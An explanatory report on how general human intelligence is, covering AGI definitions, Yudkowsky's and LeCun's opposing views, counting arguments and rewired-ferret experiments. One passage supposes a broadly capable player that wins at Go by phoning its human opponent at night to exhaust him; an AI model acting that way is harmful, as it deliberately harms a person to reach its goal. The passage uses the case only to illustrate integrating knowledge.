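# Degrees of generality in intelligence: how general humans are and how other minds could be more so

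## What "general" means when it is said of a mind

General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of mental tasks. Humans are the usual example. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs, calls human intelligence general because the same person can cook, read, argue and do mathematics. The "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI and other companies name as their goal, comes from the same idea, and most definitions of AGI use human abilities as the standard. It therefore matters how general humans are, but this is hard to settle, partly because "general" has several meanings and writers shift between them.

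Someone who calls a mind general may be claiming any of the following:

1. It can do many different tasks now.
2. It can learn to do many different tasks, including ones that nothing in its origins prepared it for.
3. It can succeed at every possible task.
4. It can match the range of tasks that humans manage.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must do the tasks straight away or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include everything, everything humans can do, or just the important part of either. A machine that could learn whatever a human can learn would satisfy one of these definitions, but when first switched on it might fail another that requires it to do the tasks without learning them first.

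We can compare Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a mouse and an adult human.

| | Deep Blue | A mouse | An adult person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does many tasks now | No, only chess | Yes, within a mouse's way of life | Yes |
| Can learn many tasks | No | Some, such as finding its way through a maze | Yes, including tasks new to the species |
| Succeeds at every possible task | No | No | No |
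| Matches the human range | No | No | Yes, by definition |

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that the chess computer Deep Blue could not play even checkers, a simpler board game. A mouse cannot play chess at all, but it feeds itself, builds a nest and avoids cats, so it is more general than Deep Blue both in what it does and in what it can learn. One mind can also be less general than another in what it does but more general in what it can learn, as a newborn baby is compared with a grown mouse: the baby can do less but will learn far more.

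No mind succeeds at every possible task, partly because it is easy to construct a task that only one specially prepared agent can do. LessWrong's *general intelligence*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a web forum, gives an example. Someone picks a long random string of characters and runs it through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint and is extremely hard to reverse. The task is to name the original string from its fingerprint. Whoever kept the string can do this at once, but if the function is secure, no other mind that fits inside the physical universe can. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define "universal intelligence" as success across all computable environments, an ideal that no human or machine fully reaches.

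The last row of the table has the opposite defect. A person matches the human range however wide or narrow it is, so a test that uses humans as the standard cannot measure how general humans are.

### Range, difficulty and differences between people

A mind's generality is the range of tasks it can do or learn to do. Its capability is the difficulty of the tasks it can manage, whatever their range. A program that progresses from school algebra to research mathematics has become more capable, and it would become more general if it also learned to run a shop.

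*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) argues that the phrase "general intelligence" has long confused generality with capability. Most people have heard of the savant who is brilliant at one thing, but few picture an assistant that can do a great variety of tasks, all of them simple. On this account, an agent is fully general if it can do all tasks up to the same level of difficulty, even if that level is low, so an agent of modest ability can be more general than a genius.

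Ranking all minds on a single scale obscures this distinction. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the futurist Ray Kurzweil's account of narrow AI, which he describes as working "at human levels or better" at its particular function. Narrow AI still ranks below humans on the scale because humans can do so many other things.

The things a mind can do are hard to count. A person who has learned to drive blue cars can drive red ones without further practice, so these shouldn't count as two abilities. In discussing robots, *Physical AI* (2026) calls the number of task names a poor proxy for breadth for much the same reason. A better unit is the domain, a group of tasks that draw on the same knowledge or skill, such as chess or face recognition. But how we group tasks into domains depends on what we know about the mind. Yudkowsky's article suggests that an ancient Greek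 would have seen smithing and sword-fighting as unrelated crafts. Someone who knows about the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps correct movements as they happen, can see that both may rely on it.

Psychologists were using the term "general intelligence" before AI existed, and they mean something different by it. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, and he inferred a common factor, now known as the g factor. It describes how people differ from one another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that g is a property of a population and doesn't measure how general any one member is. If a town of clones with identical upbringings all got identical scores, there would be no g factor, yet each of them might be able to learn plumbing, law and the violin. A strong g factor among mice would show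 that some mice are better all round than others, but not that mice can learn as wide a range of things as people can.

Yudkowsky argues by analogy that an engineer trying to build the first flying machine needs to know how birds stay up at all, and would learn little from whether some pigeons are better than others at every kind of flying. He allows that g is some evidence for general intelligence in the wider sense, but thinks the contrast between humans and chimpanzees is much stronger evidence. The same ambiguity appears in research on animal evolution, where *Domains of generality* (Buskell, 2017) identifies several non-equivalent notions of general intelligence in a single proposal about how it evolved.

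### Why it matters whether the parts work together

Two minds with the same skills may still differ in what they can do, because the skills in one may be isolated from each other. A module, which is a part of a mind specialised for one kind of task, is "encapsulated" if it has no access to the rest of the mind's knowledge. Some optical illusions seem to result from encapsulation. For example, a viewer who has measured two lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer.

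Integration is how freely the parts of a mind can use one another's information, skills and machinery. (Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, uses a similar word for something else.) Integration should make a mind more general, because a skill locked in one part cannot help with the tasks of another. A mind with ten sealed skills can do ten kinds of task. If the skills can be combined, there are also 45 possible pairs, and although most may be useless, some will allow tasks that neither skill makes possible alone. In Yudkowsky's example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, each by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

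His longer example concerns AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo only chose among legal moves on the board. A player with wider knowledge and no scruples might have telephoned Lee in the middle of the night so that he would be tired for the next game. To plan this, the player has to know that a human is choosing the opposing moves, that tired humans play worse, that a ringing telephone wakes people, and how to place a call. The player also has to combine this knowledge from several domains in one plan, because knowing about telephones is useless here without knowing about sleep.

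Integration can also happen within a single body of knowledge. If Anyone Builds It compares two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she visits, while Beth learns the map. Alice may well be quicker on her usual trips, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid the rush hour, and even plan another town's streets better, because the same knowledge serves all of these purposes. The same page claims that humans have this kind of advantage over mice because we combine our pieces of knowledge more effectively. It doesn't measure this advantage, and it notes that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of how generality works.

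A commenter on the forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suspects that people learn a new field well only when they can map it onto a domain they already think in natively. If so, a mind with a few more native domains, and the ability to translate freely between them, could learn things that we cannot. The commenter calls this a hunch, but it shows how a mind might be more general than ours without being any better at what we already do.

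### How "general" came to mean "human-level"

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the ambition to build a machine with human-level intelligence back at least to 1955 and the plans for the Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name. The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is from 1997, in a paper on future warfare that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. That paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, defines advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise take a human mind. The term was therefore defined by comparison with humans from the start, and Gubrud's main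 concern was whether such systems could replace people in work such as running a mine or planning a battle.

Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He dates the book to 2005, while Wang gives 2006 in his online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated).

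Goertzel considered the term's echo of the g factor one of its strengths, but g concerns differences between people, and he wanted a word for breadth. He was uneasy about "general", writing that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, though some can be more general than others. In 2007 Wang and Goertzel explained that they meant a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", not one able to solve every kind of problem. Their definition is about learning and doesn't mention humans.

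The human comparison still won out, partly because of what the founders were reacting against. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess and lost sight of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard the term as a slight on everyone else's research. Another reason was that humans were the only agreed example of a generally intelligent creature. Wang reports that many people now take AGI to mean a system that can solve all the problems humans can solve.

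Even that standard has narrowed. Mitchell says that when robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, people dropped physical tasks from the common definitions of AGI. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, which leaves out much of what people do all day.

Critics object to using humans as the standard for generality. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is a comparison with an ill-defined group, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and the tools available to them. Yudkowsky thinks "general" and "human-level" should stay separate terms. In his view, humans have a good deal of special equipment for running, throwing and outwitting one another, and a mind without it might be weaker than ours overall but still able to learn a huge variety of domains.

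### Three questions and the main answers

Asking how general humans are, and what could be more general, assumes that generality comes in degrees. Researchers disagree about whether it does. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues that sorts AI systems into narrow and general. It also describes a reply by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who reject the two-way split and propose five levels.

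Researchers disagree about how general human intelligence is. Yudkowsky, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, holds that people have some form of significantly more general intelligence than chimpanzees, enough to learn driving and algebra without having evolved for either, and he thinks a machine could be more general still. Goldfeder and colleagues, among them the AI researcher Yann LeCun, hold that humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered to their survival, and feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in people or in machines. The physicist David Deutsch holds that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, makes the related claim that the brain could learn anything computable,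 given enough time, memory and data.

Some of these people are answering different questions. Deutsch and Hassabis are talking about what a human could understand or learn with unlimited time, while Goldfeder and colleagues are talking about what humans do well with the time and memory they have. Both could be right about these abilities and still disagree about which should be called "general".

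## The view that humans are more general than other animals but not fully general

Yudkowsky starts by comparing humans with chimpanzees. By his figures, the two species share about 95% of their DNA, and the human brain is only about three times as large. Yet people have learned to smelt iron, prove theorems and land probes on Mars, while chimpanzees have learned nothing comparable.

Evolution can't have prepared us for each of these separately. Bees and beavers build by instinct, but humans have no instinct for building skyscrapers, because our ancestors never built them. On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares point out that humans now fly faster than a diving peregrine falcon and go deeper than a sperm whale, although our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

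Yudkowsky infers that tasks which look different must require much of the same mental work. Otherwise it would be a strange coincidence that one species outdoes all other primates at shipbuilding, smithing and spear-fighting. He suggests that all three require the cerebellum to correct movements and the ability to break a long job into smaller routines. If human brains became better at either, people would improve at all three. He admits that this example is hugely oversimplified.

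He also thinks we underestimate how much of the brain's work is shared between crafts. Someone who learns what the cortex and the cerebellum do will see more overlap. Since we still understand the brain poorly, he expects later discoveries to reveal even more, and he concludes that we should assume more overlap now. This argument only works if later discoveries also tend to reveal overlap, and some past discoveries have shown separation instead. For example, some people lose the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury but can still recognise most objects, so seeing is less unified than it feels.

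### Why chimpanzees matter more than Einstein

Yudkowsky thinks differences between people reveal little about generality, though they are much easier to study than differences between species. He gives a genetic reason in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet is an AI researcher.

If a new mental ability needs all ten of a set of genes, and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰) will have the full set, and that person's children will probably not. Natural selection has little chance to favour an ability so few people have, so complex machinery must be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. Einstein therefore had the same mental machinery as his neighbours, perhaps slightly better tuned, while humans and chimpanzees may differ by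 whole pieces of machinery. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarises the resulting scale, on which the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the immense gap between mice and chimpanzees.

The argument is about the brain's machinery, and differences in achievement can be much larger than differences in machinery. A small difference in tuning separated Einstein from people who could never have found general relativity. The gap between a Mars probe and a chimpanzee's tools may likewise exaggerate how much a single human brain differs from a chimpanzee's, especially if, as the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), human brilliance comes from sharing information across generations.

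### Degrees of generality and the limits of ours

Yudkowsky and Soares say that generality "admits of degrees". Deep Blue's chess methods did not succeed at Go, but a variant of the AlphaGo algorithm broke records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games. That made it more general than Deep Blue, but it still couldn't drive to a shop and buy milk, so it was much less general than a person.

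They advise anyone assessing generality to ask how much a mind learns rather than how much it knows. In their example of two newcomers to a town, Alice has memorised routes and Beth has a map. Alice might do better on a test of their usual trips, but if the council closed a bridge, Beth could work out a new route at once, while Alice would have to learn one.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet makes the idea of degrees more exact by ranking four ways of predicting coin flips:

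- A fixed rule always gives heads a 73% chance.
- Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads in a row.
- A person can also notice patterns in the order of the flips.
- Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that could have produced the flips so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No physical computer can run it in full.

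The table shows the share of flips each would guess correctly in the long run by always picking the more likely side. The last column uses the binary digits of pi, which look random, though a short program can generate them.

| | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Binary digits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 73% | 7% | 33% | About 50% |
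| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | About 50% |
| Attentive person | 73% | 93% | Nearly 100% | About 50% |
| Solomonoff induction | 73% | 93% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Each predictor does at least as well as the one above it in every column, so we can rank them by generality without deciding how much each column counts. The fixed rule does better at first on the first coin, because Laplace's rule needs about a dozen flips to get close to the right answer and a couple of hundred to settle on it. This drawback is small compared with the benefit of being able to handle the other coins.

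Real minds are harder to rank, because each usually does better than the others in some environments. Yudkowsky and Soares say that one mind is more general than another if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments. They admit that they can't quantify environments and challenges in a way that would make this definition formal, which they call unsatisfying.

Humans would fall well short of the top of any ranking of minds by generality. People learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although Yudkowsky considers calculus objectively much easier. Unaided, they can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game. They also can't recover a random string from its secure hash. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, adds that people would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated computer program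 picked at random does, and concludes that humans are "very far from being general intelligences".

Only some of these limits show that humans are narrower than another mind could be. As a reply to that post points out, nothing with limited computing power could predict such programs reliably, and every other physical mind would fail on the secure hash too. But a different mind might not share our trouble with calculus and chess.

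People can sometimes work around limits of this second kind. Chollet doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its eight limbs. Yudkowsky accepts that the part of the brain that controls movement may be too specialised to adapt, but he expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

### Does the lack of perfect generality make the human lead unremarkable?

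Some people move from these limits to the conclusion that "general intelligence" picks out nothing special about humans. Yudkowsky sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Some small agents can solve problems that much larger minds cannot, as the keeper of the secret string can.
2. So no mind is perfectly general, and minds differ only in how many problems they can solve.
3. So there is nothing remarkable in humans learning far more domains than chimpanzees, and no reason to expect a sharp jump in generality from an AI.

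He accepts that no mind is perfectly general but calls the final inference a continuum fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a difference of degree can't be important. By the same reasoning, a skyscraper would be nothing special compared with a garden shed, because no building is infinitely tall and buildings come in all heights.

In his essay, Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of solving problems beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight. In such a world, a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next coin flip, and no one could learn anything. Our world has regularities, and some of them hold on the Moon as well as on Earth, which is partly why people could work there. He also asks why Chollet's argument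 wouldn't equally show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees.

This answer seems right but incomplete. It shows that humans could be far more general than other animals without being fully general, but the evidence for that large lead has to come from what people actually learn. It also leaves other objections unanswered. In an essay discussed in The New Atlantis, the writer Kevin Kelly denies that humans have general-purpose minds and calls "smarter than humans" meaningless because intelligence has more than one dimension. Someone could accept Yudkowsky's view of the continuum and still agree with Kelly about this.

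A smooth change in one quantity can produce an abrupt jump in what a mind can do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of recognising the pattern ABAB, which requires remembering at least four items. An animal that can remember only three will never see the pattern, however long it looks, while one that can remember four may see it. The example doesn't show whether there are any such jumps above the human level.

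### Does "shared cognitive work" explain anything?

The claim that humans learn many domains because those domains share cognitive work might only restate that humans learn many domains. A doctor in one of Molière's plays gives this kind of explanation when he says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep.

Yudkowsky's fullest statement of the claim doesn't remove this worry. He attributes human breadth to some set of new algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources, and adds that we don't know how many of these there are. Almost any discovery about the brain would fit that description. The claim does rule out a separate inborn talent for each domain, but few people believe there is one for fields like chemical engineering. To explain human breadth, a theory has to identify the work that different domains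 share and offer a way to measure it besides counting the things people can learn.

The psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, come closer to this. They propose that humans have more information capacity, meaning the amount of information a brain can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. On this view, better tool use would help little if its results couldn't reach memory and inference, so capacity includes some of what this report calls integration. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which trace human uniqueness to one special adaptation, such as grammar or insight into other minds. A special gift for grammar wouldn't explain mathematics or toolmaking.

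The theory makes testable predictions. Humans should outperform other primates even on dull tasks such as remembering objects, and Cantlon and Piantadosi say that they do. Animals with similar densities of neurons should show similar flexibility, which they use to explain why crows and their relatives match non-human primates on many tasks. Their article argues from other people's experiments rather than reporting a new test, and the question is far from settled. Laland and Seed (2021) write in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* that human cognitive uniqueness "remains poorly understood".

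Other writers doubt that human breadth has a core. Overcoming Bias' *General Evolvable Brains* suggests that the brain may be an extra-large toolbox of mental modules that, like the chemical pathways in a single-celled organism, can connect in many ways with little overall structure. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments and denies that it is a unified capacity.

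Yudkowsky can accept more of this than his phrase "central cognitive capability" suggests. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) already described general intelligence as a system of specialised processes that depend on one another. His view requires different tasks to draw on the same processes, but there could be many such processes. His claim is also about how humans do these tasks, and machines may do them differently. He notes, for example, that superhuman Go did not require general AI, contrary to some serious predictions.

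Kaj Sotala, who also writes on AI and the mind, suggested more specifically in a comment on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module". It would build specialised modules for particular domains without being generally intelligent itself. The same process would then give an accountant and a surgeon their quite different skills. *Cognitive Plasticity and Cortical Modules* similarly proposes that a species' capacity to learn skills depends on which specialised brain circuits it has, how flexibly it can coordinate them, and how far it can customise them.

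Sotala's suggestion also helps predict where human learning will fail. In a later paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala reviews research on expertise and stresses that practice builds skill only when people get good feedback. He cites a comparison of professions in which weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists do not. If our generality lies in building skills from feedback, we should be general only across domains that provide it. For example, a doctor who never learns what happened to her patients may not improve in thirty years.

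### A mind that is weaker than ours but still general

Yudkowsky thinks generality may not require roughly human ability in everything else, and that the two may occur together in humans only because of how we evolved. Humans are the only species we know of with this breadth, and we have all the earlier primate and hominid abilities as well as whatever makes us general. We can't tell from one example which of these generality needs. A weaker mind with only the necessary ones could still be general. No one has yet observed such a mind, and he doesn't expect it to resemble a disabled human.

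A more general mind might be possible but less powerful than a specialized one that takes the same effort to build. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives a toy model in which a mind has scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three. Suppose that minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most even mind is the weakest, and a builder who wants power would choose the most lopsided. The numbers are invented, but if the real trade-offs are similar, evolution and engineers might both favor more specialized minds.

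The idea of a weak generalist is also hard to reconcile with the information-capacity theory. If human breadth comes from capacity, a mind with much less capacity would also be narrower, because a mind that can hold only three items in memory can't grasp any pattern that requires four. A weak generalist could probably lack our skill at throwing, but it might need nearly as much memory as we have.

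## The view that human intelligence is specialised

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks that even Yudkowsky's qualified claim goes too far. He said on The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (15 December 2025) that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us.

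Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kind of problem it learns from, but he called human brains "extremely general" because he thinks they could in theory learn anything computable. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

LeCun had been saying this for some time, including in an older interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, and in a lecture covered by Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*. In the interview he started to say that humans are "only slightly more general than" something else before the interviewer interrupted. He seems to accept that generality comes in degrees and to think humans don't have much of it. In February 2026 he made the case at length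 with three co-authors, including Goldfeder.

LeCun expects machines to surpass humans eventually in every domain where humans are intelligent. A writer in the Alignment Forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* points out that this is what most people mean by AGI, so the disagreement can seem to be only about terminology. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the term does harm, because researchers who think humans are general will try to copy them and neglect useful tasks that humans can't do. Their answer depends on the empirical claim that there are many such tasks and that people can't learn to do them well.

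### Circular definitions and Moravec's paradox

People give two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as walking over rough ground, threading a needle and planning a journey. The other is that humans can specialise in almost anything, becoming surgeons, plumbers or chess masters. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because the list of tasks comes from what humans do. If bats chose the tasks, they would presumably include catching moths by echolocation, and humans would seem limited.

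This is a fair objection to anyone who defines generality as the range of things humans can do. It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who measure generality by the range of environments a mind can handle. Neither bats nor humans evolved to work on the Moon, so that test isn't biased towards humans, yet only humans have managed it.

Goldfeder and colleagues next argue that our sense of what is difficult misleads us. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while some tasks people find hard, such as chess, are much easier for them. Our ancestors' survival depended on moving about, not on playing chess, so natural selection equipped us very well for walking but not for chess. Walking feels easy because we are so good at it. LeCun often makes the same point by comparing robots with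 cats. In February 2026, he told an audience in India that no robot could yet do what a cat can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

Biology also gives some reason to expect specialists. An organism with traits for several environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them, so selection tends to favour a close fit to local conditions. The success of rats and crows suggests that it sometimes favours generalists instead.

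The paradox shows that human abilities are uneven, but not that they are narrow. People, unlike cats, can learn chess and calculus without an inherited faculty for either. Computers are also a doubtful standard for which tasks are easy, because they have unusual strengths of their own. Even chess took them longer than expected. LeCun recalls that in the 1960s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a computer champion within ten years, but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until about three decades later.

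### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player of all time, so he shows how far a human can adapt to the game. But the best programs are much stronger, and Goldfeder and colleagues say it is no longer particularly hard to write one that would beat him. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since nearly all humans are terrible at it and he is much less so.

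LeCun's explanation is that humans lack the speed and memory to search the tree of possible moves. If each player always has 30 legal moves, the game can go 900 ways after one move by each side, 810,000 after two and 729 million after three. A computer can work through a good part of such a tree, while a person follows a few branches and judges the rest by feel. Hindustan Times reports that LeCun's other examples are solving equations and planning routes. Ten towns can be joined in 181,440 round trips, counting each route and its reverse as one, and a computer can compare them all far faster than a person could.

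These examples are mainly about capability rather than generality. Carlsen can play chess, and he could also learn to cook or to repair a roof. His weakness at chess counts against his generality only if people must meet a certain standard to count as able to do a task. If they must do it about as well as the best machine, then humans can't play chess, plan routes or solve equations. More tasks will follow as machines improve, so humans will become less general without having changed. A fixed standard would avoid this result, but the higher it is, the more specialised people look. Neither LeCun nor Hassabis proposes where to set it.

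Hassabis found it amazing that humans had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. According to The Decoder, Hassabis said that Carlsen may not play perfectly, but he has a finite memory and limited time to decide on a move.

Inventing a game and playing it well are different achievements. Chess programs play superbly but did not invent chess, and a child can make up a game and still play it badly. Invention is better evidence of general intelligence, because nothing in our ancestors' lives required board games, while winning shows skill in a single domain. But inventions are evidence about groups as much as about individual brains, since no single person designed the 747 and players kept changing the rules of chess for centuries.

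LeCun could also say that people invented chess to suit human minds, with 64 squares and six kinds of piece. A game with a million squares might be just as interesting to some other mind, but it would never have caught on with us.

### Blind spots and the number of possible tasks

This possible reply is an example of the most ambitious part of the case, which is that we feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack them", as Goldfeder and colleagues put it. In the older interview, LeCun illustrates this with a container of gas. We can measure its pressure, volume and temperature, but these leave out the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists call the missing information entropy, and we experience the untracked motion as heat. LeCun suggests that this motion could have strong structure that we are not wired to perceive.

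He is right that feeling general is no evidence of being general, since a narrow mind might feel the same. Many people who are colour-blind from birth don't suspect it until they take a test. But the test exists because other people noticed the difference, and humans collectively can also discover some of what they miss. For example, we can't hear most of a bat's calls, but we know about them because someone built a detector. There may be blind spots that nobody could ever detect, but neither side can use them as evidence.

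LeCun uses a counting argument to try to show how much we must be missing. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose each fibre is either on or off at any moment, and a visual task is a yes-or-no question about the resulting pattern, such as whether there is a cat in view. To do the task, the brain needs a function, which is a rule that gives the right answer for every pattern.

Two fibres have four possible patterns: both off, both on, only the first on, or only the second on. A rule assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. The number of rules grows extremely fast as we add fibres.

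| Fibres | Possible patterns | Possible yes-or-no rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 10³⁰⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | About 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | 2 to the power of the number of patterns |

In the interview, LeCun gives "two to the one million" as the number of rules, but that is the number of patterns. The number of rules is far larger, which helps his argument.

If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each can store 32 bits, then the whole brain stores 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits and has at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different states. Even if every state gave a different rule, the brain could follow only a tiny fraction of the rules that exist. To be ready for any rule, it would need one bit to store the answer to each pattern, so it has enough storage for an eye with at most 51 fibres. LeCun concludes that we are "ridiculously specialized".

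The arithmetic is sound, but a similar result holds for anything made of matter. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe stored one bit, a mind made of all of them could follow any rule on up to 265 fibres, far short of a million. Humans, mice and every possible AI can follow a share of the rules that is practically zero, so we can't use that share to judge which of them is more general. Comparing the raw numbers of states doesn't help either, because that only measures storage, and twenty-one 20-terabyte hard disks would have more states than the brain.

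Almost all of these rules are also useless. They assign yes and no to the patterns without any regularity, so the shortest way to state one is to list all its answers. A count of tasks is informative about generality only if it is limited to tasks with some structure or use. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the goal they propose for AI to tasks with "utility", but they don't define the word.

### A scrambled eye and the rewired ferrets

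LeCun has a better argument, also about the eye. In his thought experiment, someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that sends each fibre's signal to the wrong place, always the same one. The brain receives as much information as before, but LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, which works well because neighbouring points in a scene usually belong together. After the shuffle, signals from two neighbouring points on a face would reach neurons that are far apart and not connected to each other.

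Unlike the count, this example can rank minds, because shuffling the pixels would affect some learners and not others. In the simplest kind of artificial neural network, every input connects to every unit in the next layer, and the network starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the pixels in the same way every time makes no difference to how well it can learn. A convolutional network, which LeCun compares to the visual cortex, learns less well from shuffled images because it examines small patches of the image. Its built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related is part of its inductive bias, the set of assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some generalisations from its data over others. The simpler network is more general in this one respect, but it usually needs more examples to learn to recognise ordinary pictures.

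The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets, whose visual pathways are still immature. They damaged some of the usual destinations of the fibres from the eye and cut off the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex, from its normal input. Fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus instead, and it passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

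Two papers in *Nature* in 2000 reported the results. In one, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found that many neurons in the rewired auditory cortex responded best to lines at a particular angle. Neurons that responded to similar angles were clustered together, as in normal visual cortex, but the layout was less orderly.

Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether the ferrets could use these signals to see. They rewired one side of each ferret's brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light. During training, they showed the light only to the normal side. Then they showed a light where only the rewired pathway could detect it. The ferrets went to the spout for light, so they treated the signal as light even though it reached the auditory cortex. They could also tell striped patterns apart through this pathway, though less sharply than through the normal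 one.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each area of cortex can serve only its usual sense. They don't refute LeCun, who imagines changing how the signals are arranged. Sur and his colleagues changed where the signals went, but the fibres kept roughly their normal order. LeCun also claimed only that a scrambled eye would never work as well as a normal one, and the ferrets' poorer vision fits that. The cortex may be quite flexible about which sense it serves but much less flexible about how its input is arranged. That would be a real specialisation, though it would limit us little in a world where nearby points do tend to belong together.

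### Armstrong's doubts about general minds

LeCun thinks humans in particular are specialised. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then an AI risk researcher, asked whether any mind could perform well across many domains without being far worse than specialists. He suggests in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* that the concept of general intelligence may be too simple, because it lets us reduce many separate abilities to the single statement that something is intelligent.

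His evidence came from the history of AI. Researchers had hoped for general intelligence since 1956 but had repeatedly produced something narrower. Some programs won at chess but could do nothing else, another won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and self-driving cars could do little besides drive. Whatever confidence someone had in 1956 that general intelligence was feasible should therefore have fallen.

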